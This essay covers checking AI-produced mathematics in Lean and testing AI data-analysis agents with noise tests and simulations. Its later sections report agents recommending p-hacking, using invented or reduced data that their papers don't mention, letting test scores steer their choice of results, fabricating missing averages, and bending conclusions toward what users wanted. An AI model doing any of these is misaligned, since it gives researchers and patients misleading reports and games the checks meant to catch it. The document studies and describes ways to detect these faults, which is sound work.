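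The referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct. Tao complained that good writing no longer indicates a good proof, and here poor writing didn't indicate a bad proof either.

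*Continual Graph Memory* also tested its own harness, Ansatz, on the ten problems, but graded the results differently, using a second language model to compare them with the published answers. The paper states that these grades aren't reviews of the proofs, so they amount to outcome scoring.

### What Lean checks

A referee can miss an error, and 30 referees can't keep up with systems that write a proof for a few dollars. A computer can instead check proofs written in the programming language Lean. An author writes the definitions, theorem and proof as code, usually using Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that programmers have written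 versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

If the pooled answer about kidney stones were written as a proof in Lean, the author would have to state the missing premise that the two groups of patients were similar. The kernel accepts a step only if a rule permits it, and no rule leads from the two success rates alone to the conclusion. But Lean has no information about the patients, so it would accept this premise even though it is false.

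The author could also cheat, perhaps unintentionally, by defining "more effective" as "successful in a larger share of patients". The proof would then take one line and the kernel would accept it, but the error would now be in the definition.

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does each step follow from earlier ones? | The kernel |
| Does the proof rely on gaps or extra axioms? | A list of its axioms, which Lean can print |
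| Do the formal theorem and its definitions mean what the author intended? | Someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean |
| Does a written proof use the same argument as the code? | Someone who compares the two |
| Is the result new, important and properly credited? | A specialist in the field |

Most mathematicians write in ordinary prose, so somebody has to translate their work into Lean. Translation by an AI system is called *autoformalisation*.

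### A verified theorem with a wrong proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a successful translation may offer no support for the original text. Their simplest example is this theorem:

> Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. Then p(x) ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1.

The theorem is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1), where the square is never negative and x + 1 isn't negative when x ≥ −1. Bastounis and colleagues wrote a wrong proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that neither factor is negative for x ≥ −1.

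Setting x = 0 refutes both claims. The polynomial equals 1 there, but the wrong factorisation gives (−1) × 1 = −1, and its first factor is negative. These are errors of fact by the definitions used here, since the conclusion would follow if both claims were true, but the written argument does not prove the theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues gave the incorrect written proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model returned a proof with the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. This verified the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong. A reader who knows only that "the proof has been checked in Lean" would mistakenly trust the written proof.

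Their second example begins with a correct written proof, but Lean checked a different proof of the same theorem. In a symmetric table of numbers, the entry in row i and column j equals the entry in row j and column i. The theorem is that the trace of such a table's square (the sum of the square's diagonal entries) is never negative. The written proof first changes coordinates so that all the entries off the diagonal become zero. The Lean proof, which is also valid, skips this step and uses the symmetry directly to write the trace as a sum of squares.

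The cause is the way these systems work:

1. The system receives a correct Lean version of the theorem and a written proof.
2. It drafts a Lean proof, using the written proof as a guide.
3. Lean checks the draft. If it fails, the system revises it and tries again.
4. The system stops when Lean accepts a proof of the theorem.

Nothing in this loop compares the accepted proof with the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, a faithful translation can't pass, so the system has to find a different argument. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone would still have to compare the result with the written proof.

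Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem for every case. Their result is about the worst cases, so we can't infer from it how often translations of real papers go wrong. Their comparison with an actual paper is more useful for that.

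### The mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time, a breakdown mathematicians call *blow-up*. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can, with a paper in ordinary mathematical prose and a collection of Lean files.

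Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns an equation in which a given function F determines an unknown function φ. The lemma limits the size of φ and its first m derivatives by the size of F and its derivatives. The closest Lean theorem has a different limit:

- Paper: size of φ up to m derivatives ≤ constant × size of F up to m + 4 derivatives
- Lean: size of φ up to m derivatives ≤ constant × size of F up to m + 5 derivatives

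The paper requires six derivatives of F to control φ and its first two derivatives, and the Lean code requires seven. The Lean theorem is weaker because it assumes more about F to reach the same conclusion.

The extra derivative comes from a different calculation. Both versions split F into waves, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid. If we control m + 4 derivatives of F, the size of wave k falls at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4), where |k| is the point's distance from the centre. Solving the equation removes one power of |k| from this bound, and taking m derivatives removes another m, leaving 1/|k|³. The number of grid points at distance about r is roughly proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r² over all r, which is finite. The Lean proof instead uses a sum with a fourth power, which needs one more derivative.

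So the sum in the paper does converge. The mismatch means that Lean hasn't checked the lemma as the paper states it, but it is no evidence that the lemma is false. Other parts of the Lean code have the same m + 5.

A second, deeper mismatch concerns an integral involving pressure, which the paper bounds as part of an argument that two solutions of the equations must be identical. The Lean version bounds it differently, and neither bound simply replaces the other. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two solutions, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place. The Lean bound is proved by a different method that avoids a published theorem the paper cites. It is also stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's bound allows exceptions at negligible sets of times, such as isolated moments.

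Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They take no position on whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and say that it needs the same peer review as any other proof. They have examined OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations only briefly, but expect to find substantial mismatches there too.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied publicly. It could point out that it described the Lean files as formalisations of the *results* in its papers, which doesn't promise a check of every lemma. That would be a fair defence of the theorem, but it wouldn't help a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 and needs to know whether it holds with four extra derivatives. The Lean theorem supports only the version with five.

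Such comparisons may become easier. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, it found each of these two in about three minutes. Confirming them by hand was, in their words, "delicate and highly time consuming".

### 722 manuscripts

Lean becomes more important as the number of proofs grows. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) reports that the company formalised each of the ten arguments. People and the model prepared those manuscripts together.

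On 6 October OpenAI released far more manuscripts at once. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of related results. Most took about three hours of computing each. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain issues, and promised to publish corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public.

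The first corrections came within a day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October after someone identified a sign error in a proof. It also revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. About 42% of the main results had a formal version. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), thezvi notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

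The withdrawals fit what we would expect, because a sign error is a false line in a calculation and the kernel would have rejected it. But three withdrawals over one error can't show how much safer the formalised results are.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the original 722, but specialists had barely started reading, so this isn't an estimate of the error rate. Grading all 722 would take more than 1,000 days of expert time if each manuscript took as long as a First Proof solution, and many may be harder to check. The formal versions reduce this work, but the written arguments in the 42% of manuscripts that have them could still differ from the Lean code, as they do in the Navier–Stokes paper.

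### When the formal statement is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the Lean version of the theorem is correct. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, provide good evidence that writing a correct version is hard, even for experts. They took 50 papers published since 2020 in the *Annals*, one of the top mathematics journals, and translated the main theorem of each, but not its proof, into Lean by hand. The work took ten months, and the team reviewed every statement in depth.

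They then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol to search for mistakes, and checked the findings themselves:

| Result of the audit | Papers |
|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| Mistake in the Lean statement | 11 |
| Assumption missing from the published theorem | 7 |

So 22% of the statements were wrong despite careful work by people who knew both the mathematics and the language. Browning and colleagues corrected them before release, and nobody has found another mistake since, though the models could have missed some.

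The seven faults in the published papers were nearly all trivial. In one theorem, the upper limit for a probability includes the logarithm of a number ℓ. If ℓ = 1, the logarithm and the limit are both 0, but the probability is greater than 0. The theorem needs the condition that ℓ is at least 2, which is missing from the paper. An expert would supply this condition without noticing, but a literal translation into Lean omits it and produces a false theorem.

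Other conventions are harder to make explicit. For example, the phrase "a solution of the equation" has several technical meanings, and Browning and colleagues sometimes had to ask a paper's authors what they meant.

Their selection probably favoured easy cases. They started with the theorems that were simplest to state in Lean, and 36 of the 50 needed no definitions that Mathlib lacked. A larger collection, FormalConjectures, contains 3,604 formal statements and has had 511 corrections for mistranslation, about one for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed more than one.

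A surprisingly easy proof can be a sign that the formal theorem is misstated. Suppose a theorem begins "let n be a whole number greater than 5 and less than 3". No such number exists, so Lean will accept any conclusion about n, and the proof takes one line. Browning and colleagues therefore told the models to look for unexpectedly simple proofs or disproofs. This test works best on theorems that are supposed to be difficult.

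By 2 October, other groups had submitted accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems. If the 11 faulty statements had still been in the collection, some of those submissions might have been valid proofs of the wrong theorem, and the kernel would still have accepted them.

### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of 1/2. The function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers.

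Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files rather than an ordinary paper, according to HeadTopics' Japanese-language report *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). No person could check so much code by hand. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib stated that the theorem and its proof were correct.

Their confidence rests on several separate checks, many of them by Andrew Sutherland of MIT. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a report in Chinese, and HeadTopics describe them:

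- *The steps.* All the files compiled without errors, and the kernel accepted them. So did independent checkers, including one written in another programming language, Rust.
- *Hidden assumptions.* The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof doesn't assume the hypothesis or anything else unproved.
- *The statement.* Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matches the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. Sutherland also tested whether the proof yields other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to it.

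The checks on the statement are especially important because formal statements often turn out to be wrong. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once, but a faulty definition could also make it wrong. That risk is much smaller here than for 50 newly translated theorems, because this definition is short enough for people to read and was in Mathlib before Alpöge's announcement.

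None of this requires anyone to understand the argument. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of it. The Fields Medal winner James Maynard says that no human does, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). With this proof, even number theorists are in the position Hardwig described for laymen. They have good reasons to believe the result but can't assess the reasoning behind it.

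Readable versions are being written. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who repeated the computer checks and found no errors, has published a draft that explains the methods. Referees will need to check such texts separately, because the kernel has checked only the code. A summary of 17 million lines must omit almost everything, and readers will have to judge whether what remains is enough to support the conclusion.

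The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. In December, it hadn't decided whether Alpöge should receive its $1 million prize. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". Mathematicians are also still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

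## Testing methods in data analysis, research papers and medicine

Data analysis has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, because no program can determine from a table of patients whether a comparison between them is fair. Software developers can at least run a program and see whether it works. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that an AI system analysing biological data usually can't do the experiment that would settle whether its conclusion is true.

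A tester can check a system's method without judging its prose by running it on data where the right answer is already known. If the system keeps getting that answer wrong, its method is unsound. Most of the systems in this section are *agents*, language models that write and run code, then use the output to choose their next step.

### The noise test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether it can trust an agent to analyse drug trials. It gives the agent 1,000 datasets in which the drug has no effect. A sound analysis at the 5% level will still report an effect in about 50 of them. The number will vary a little by chance, but it will almost always be between 30 and 70.

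Now suppose the agent tests five outcomes in each trial, such as pain, sleep and blood pressure, and reports only the one with the lowest p-value. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five tests find nothing is 0.95⁵ = 0.774. The agent will therefore report an effect in 1 − 0.774 = 22.6% of the datasets, or about 226. Each report might look perfect, with a suitable test and a correctly calculated p-value, so the error is visible only in the total number of reported effects.

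The hospital could use fewer datasets if the error is this large. With 100, it would expect about 23 false findings instead of 5. An agent that tried only two outcomes would produce about 10, which is too close to 5 for a test of 100 datasets to distinguish reliably.

The easiest way to make these datasets is to take a real trial and randomly shuffle which patients are labelled as having taken the drug. This breaks any link between drug and outcome but leaves the rest of the data as messy as before. The tester has to keep each patient's readings together when shuffling. In the earlier example of 20 patients with 20 blood-pressure readings each, the unsuitable t-test will then report an effect in roughly 600 of 1,000 datasets. Shuffling single readings would make them independent, and the t-test would pass.

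*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) ran agents on data without a real relationship and asked them to answer research questions on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). One agent gave 80 to the claim that people with children are less likely to have affairs. The vast majority of the false "yes" answers had at least one of two causes: the agent misunderstood statistical significance, or it tried several models and chose the most significant one.

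Agents also search for significant results when users want them to. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare two versions of a product. In several sessions, it recommended *p-hacking*, which means adjusting an analysis until the p-value falls below 0.05. For example, it suggested removing the days with unfavourable readings. Each extra comparison used to take analysts hours, which limited how many they ran, but an agent can run another in moments. The company now audits completed sessions for p-hacking.

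The noise test has two large weaknesses. An agent that always answers "no effect" passes it easily. So does the method of comparing totals used in the pooled answer about kidney stones, because shuffling the treatments among the 700 patients also breaks the link between treatment and stone size. Both groups then have a similar mix of stones, so comparing the totals becomes fair.

### Data with a known answer

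Simulated data can expose the error in the pooled answer's method only if they keep the link between treatment and stone size. Suppose we simulate 700 patients and assign them to treatments as the doctors did, with 87 small and 263 large stones for open surgery and 270 small and 80 large for keyhole surgery. We make the two treatments equally good, with each succeeding in 90% of small stones and 70% of large ones. On average, the pooled success rates will then be 75% for open surgery and 85% for keyhole surgery.

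If we repeat this 1,000 times, a standard test on the totals will show keyhole surgery to be better in about 940 of the datasets. If we instead compare patients with stones of the same size and combine the two comparisons in one test, we will find a difference in only about 50.

Simulated data can also show whether a method misses real effects. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) tests for both this mistake and false positives. To test for false positives, it shuffles the treatment in three studies, 34 times each, and runs an agent on all 102 datasets. It then runs the agent again on many small subsamples of each dataset to estimate a p-value corrected for the agent's own choices. To see whether the corrected test still finds real effects, it adds small known effects, of 0.127 and 0.190 standard deviations of the outcome, to 200 simulated trials.

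A simulation only tests for problems its designer thought of. A designer who didn't suspect that stone size mattered would leave it out, and the comparison of totals would pass.

For some real datasets, the correct answer is known in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) has language models classify scientific peer reviews as written by a person or by AI, as a researcher might if they wanted to show that AI-written reviews are common. The reviews date from 2020, before the public had access to capable language models, so any analysis that finds a substantial share of AI-written reviews must be wrong. Someone without statistical training could think of a check like this.

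### Rerunning an analysis and changing its details

Rerunning the same code on the same data should give the same numbers. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks from 54 published papers, with the original data and code, and describes the agents as beginning to be reliable at executing established analyses. It leaves open whether they can choose a suitable method. Reproducing a result also doesn't show that the original method was suitable. For example, rerunning the analysis of the kidney-stone totals would give 78% and 83% every time.

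Reproducing an analysis is harder if the agent has to write the code from a paper's description. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) found that most of the resulting errors came from papers that didn't fully specify their methods, and fewer from the agents. A failed reproduction therefore doesn't show that the original analysis was wrong, since the paper may only have left something out.

A user can also ask the model the same question again and let it choose a new analysis. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) did this with six models and found that the output differed even between runs with identical settings. It recommends many runs, with models from at least two providers. If the conclusions vary, the user knows not to rely on any one of them, but models that agree may still be making the same mistake.

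A more informative test is to change one detail and see whether the conclusion responds as it should. Swapping the labels "drug" and "placebo" should reverse the conclusion, while reordering the rows should leave it unchanged.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, applied this idea to Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine learning research and write papers about it. They asked each system to choose four of 20 datasets on which to test its method, and shuffled the list each time. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 instead favored easy datasets when the list included the best previous score on each one. With those scores, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% without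 them.

The user's opinion shouldn't matter either. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing prior beliefs often reported opposing conclusions from the same data, in politics, public health, psychology and biology.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) shows where such a bias can enter an analysis. It ran Claude Code 20 times on the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. When the prompt told the agent to select results supporting the hypothesis, the estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. This error of method occurs in the last step, when the agent draws a conclusion from the estimates, so a reader who checked only the estimates would have missed it.

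### Studies of AI research agents

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the two systems cheat. They invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. Because the task was new, no model had seen the answers in training. They then flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Nobody can predict random flips, so even a program that has learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score suggests that the system has looked at the test labels.

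Four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs scored between 97% and 100%. The test could show that a score was impossible, but Luo and colleagues had to read the code to find out why. The two systems had sometimes used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset, and some of the resulting papers didn't mention this. Neither system had peeked, which is what the test was designed to detect.

They tested selective reporting as well. Each system had five finished experiments and had to choose the best. In the original version, the experiment with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. In the altered version, Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores and left everything else alone. Researchers are supposed to use test scores only once, after making their choice, so the reversal shouldn't have affected it. These are the results of 200 trials for each system and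 version:

| System and version | Chose the experiment ranked first in training | Chose the one ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

Test scores influenced which experiments both systems chose, more strongly in The AI Scientist v2. This is the same error as reporting the best of five outcomes, and it makes methods look better than they are. Both systems used models that are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. But a better language model wouldn't fully fix the problem, which comes partly from giving the component that chooses an experiment access to the test scores.

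Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents a harder task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

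The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One criticism was that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated, found no effect, and presented this as a substantive result. An experiment that small might well show no effect even if the idea works.

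Model judges had noticed many of the same problems, so the difficulty in this case was less in detecting the errors than in fixing them. The agents had to submit their drafts for AI review, and no review recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. They also left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

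Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew they were grading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the results don't seem to depend on one model. A rejection doesn't prove that a paper contains an error of method, because the scores also covered clarity and originality.

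### Finding errors in finished papers

The tests described so far require access to the system that did the analysis, but reviewers usually have only the paper. In an early test of whether a language model could help reviewers, Liu and Shah inserted errors into 13 papers, and the model found the errors in seven. Later tests used published research. Luo and colleagues cite SPOT, a 2025 benchmark, as showing that models struggled to reliably find errors in academic manuscripts.

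Some errors leave no trace in the finished paper. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent conducting a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. The agent couldn't read some of the tables it needed, so it made up the missing averages from rough descriptions and assumptions, then reported a combined effect with a p-value of 0.047. The comments in its code recorded what it had done, but a reader of the final numbers would have had no reason to suspect it. According to the benchmark paper, such fabrication was rare.

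Luo and colleagues measured how much it helps to see the code and logs. They collected 200 AI-generated research projects for each of four faults: a poor choice of datasets, training on test data, misuse of performance measures, and selective reporting. Half of the projects in each set contained the fault, in some cases because Luo and colleagues had planted it. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then looked for it:

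| What the judge saw | Accuracy | Recall | False alarms among sound projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The judge did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. Access to the logs and code raised its recall by 31 points and reduced false alarms. The judge had a description of the fault to look for, so it might do worse at finding unexpected faults.

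Precision depends on how common the faults are. Here, half of the projects were faulty, and 72% of the flags were correct when the judge had the logs and code. If a journal received 1,000 papers and 100 contained the fault, the judge would flag 78 of the faulty papers and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only 22% of its flags would be correct. An editor could still use the flags to decide which papers to examine first, but a flag alone wouldn't justify rejecting a paper.

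People may be better at checking published results than models working mostly alone. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that checked whether published social science results could be reproduced. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some had ChatGPT take the lead. The assisted teams did better than the AI-led ones but no better than those without AI.

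### Right answers with flawed reasoning in medicine

Developers often test models on medical exam questions, where outcome scoring can miss flawed reasoning, as it can in mathematics. Jin and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 with vision often gave flawed reasons for correct answers to medical questions about images.

Suppose a screening test detects 90% of people who have a certain disease, and gives a false positive in 9% of people who don't. A woman tests positive, and her doctor asks a chatbot whether she probably has the disease:

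> Only 1% of women her age have this disease, so she probably doesn't have it.

The conclusion is right. Of 10,000 women her age, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without it, 891 test positive. Her chance of having the disease is therefore 90 out of 981, or about 9%. But the chatbot ignored the test result, and its reasoning would put her chance at 1%.

If she instead belonged to a group of patients with symptoms, 30% of whom have the disease, the same reasoning would give "only 30% have it, so she probably doesn't". The correct probability that she has it is 81%, because 2,700 of the 3,330 positive tests in a group of 10,000 would come from people with the disease. Changing this one detail reveals an error that outcome scoring would have missed in the original question.

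A clinician who grades the reasoning separately from the answer could detect the error without changing the question. Grading the reasoning takes longer than changing the question, and a clinician can overlook an omission, as the raters of the trauma-report explanation did before the audit. Changing the question, however, requires someone who knows what the new answer should be.

In medical statistics, the p-value provides some evidence about the method behind a conclusion. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, used this to build P-Bench, a benchmark of 425 tasks from medicine, biology and economics. An agent gets a research question and a dataset. It has to choose a statistical test, run it, and decide whether there is an effect at the 5% level. The benchmark compares its decision and p-value with an analysis that experts have checked. GPT-5.4 got these results:

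| Tasks | Right decision | Right decision and similar p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92.9% | 64.7% |
| Hard | 58.3% | 30.5% |

If the expert analysis gives p = 0.03, the benchmark counts any p-value from about 0.008 to 0.05 as similar. On the hard tasks, nearly half of GPT-5.4's right decisions came with a p-value outside that range, and tossing a coin would have produced the right decision half of the time.

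One task was to determine whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the share of cancer cells in the sample. A few tumours with extreme values dominate the data. GPT-5.4 identified these outliers but still used linear regression, which they can strongly distort, and reported a significant relationship. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, showed no significant relationship.

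Miao and colleagues also trained small models on 8,642 simulated tasks with known answers. The larger model made the right decision on 65.8% of the hard tasks, better than GPT-5.4, but gave a similar p-value on only 33.0%. The researchers acknowledge that several tests may be defensible for the same task, so some of the mismatches could be reasonable choices that differ from the experts'.

### When there is no single right method

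If experts choose different methods for the same data, a grader who compares an answer with one reference analysis may only be measuring agreement with the expert who produced it. This is a general objection to calling anything outside mathematics an error of method.

Experts disagree a great deal, even when they analyze the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data on football referees and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they were, and nine didn't. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran a similar study on brain scans in 2020, and the results also varied with the teams' choices.

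AI analysts also disagree. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents study ten years of trading in an American stock fund. The agents' estimates of how fast trading volume had changed varied widely, and the choice to measure volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, the estimates were almost identical. The two measures answer slightly different questions and neither is wrong, so a good answer would say which one it used.

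The agents then reviewed each other's reports, which barely reduced their disagreement. Seeing the five top-rated reports did reduce it, but Gao and Xiao think the agents were mostly imitating those reports. Agreement among AI analysts is therefore weak evidence that they have found the best method.

But some disagreement comes from mistakes. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets, including the one on referees, and had a model check the code and logs of each. It passed only 67%. The failures included invented results and analyses that estimated the wrong quantity. The analyses that passed still disagreed, sometimes about the direction of an effect.

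Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions, telling some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and openly encouraging others to search for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two groups, depending on the dataset. The judge rejected 57% of the analyses by agents told to search hard for support, compared with 23% under neutral instructions. Removing the rejected analyses reduced the effect of the instructions but didn't eliminate it.

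An answer can be misleading even if each choice behind it is defensible, because the agent may have run many analyses and reported only the most favourable one. The noise test would reveal this selective reporting.

Gao and Xiao tried to separate defensible choices from errors in ten published papers:

1. One agent lists the choices that the analysts could have made, such as which patients or companies to include.
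2. A second agent rates each option as valid or invalid before anyone has seen what result it gives.
3. A third agent runs all the valid combinations.
4. A fourth agent checks the code, and nobody reads the results until it has passed.

The order of the steps matters because people easily find objections to a method once they dislike its result. For two of the ten papers, the published effect either changed direction or lost significance at the 5% level in every valid combination. In three papers, the second agent rated the paper's own main choice as invalid. One of these had selected its sample using a variable that the treatment could have affected, which is the same mistake as splitting patients by their blood pressure after they have taken the drug.

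A language model made the ratings and could be wrong about some of these choices, but its objections are specific enough for a statistician to check. They also suggest that a choice is defensible if people who know the field would accept it without knowing its result, and if it doesn't produce too many false findings on data with no effect. An answer that depends on such a choice contains an error of method only if it is stated with more certainty than the other defensible choices allow. For example, if the conclusion changes when we count shares instead of dollars, the answer has to include that fact.

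### Who can run and design these tests

Most of these tests separate the skill of designing a check from the work of running it. Non-experts can therefore do more than they could by reading the answer alone, if an expert has prepared the test:

| Test | Can a non-expert run it? | Can a non-expert design it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise test | Yes, by counting the reported effects | Only for simple data, because shuffling the wrong thing hides errors |
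| Simulated data with a known answer | Yes, by comparing the answers | Rarely, because the designer must know which problems to include |
| Rerunning the analysis | Yes | Yes |
| Changing a detail that shouldn't matter | Yes | Often, as with the order of a list |
| Changing a detail that should matter | Yes | Only if they can work out the new answer |
| Searching logs and code with a model judge | Yes, but not confirm what it flags | No |
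| Grading by authors or clinicians | No | No |
| Comparing all defensible analyses | Yes, with suitable software | No, because someone must rule out the invalid ones |

Cost is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Running Gao and Xiao's 150 agents through three rounds of work cost $1,558, or about $3.50 per agent per round. At that rate, a noise test would cost around $3,500 with 1,000 datasets, or $350 with 100. A hospital could afford either, but it would still need a statistician to decide what to shuffle in the data.
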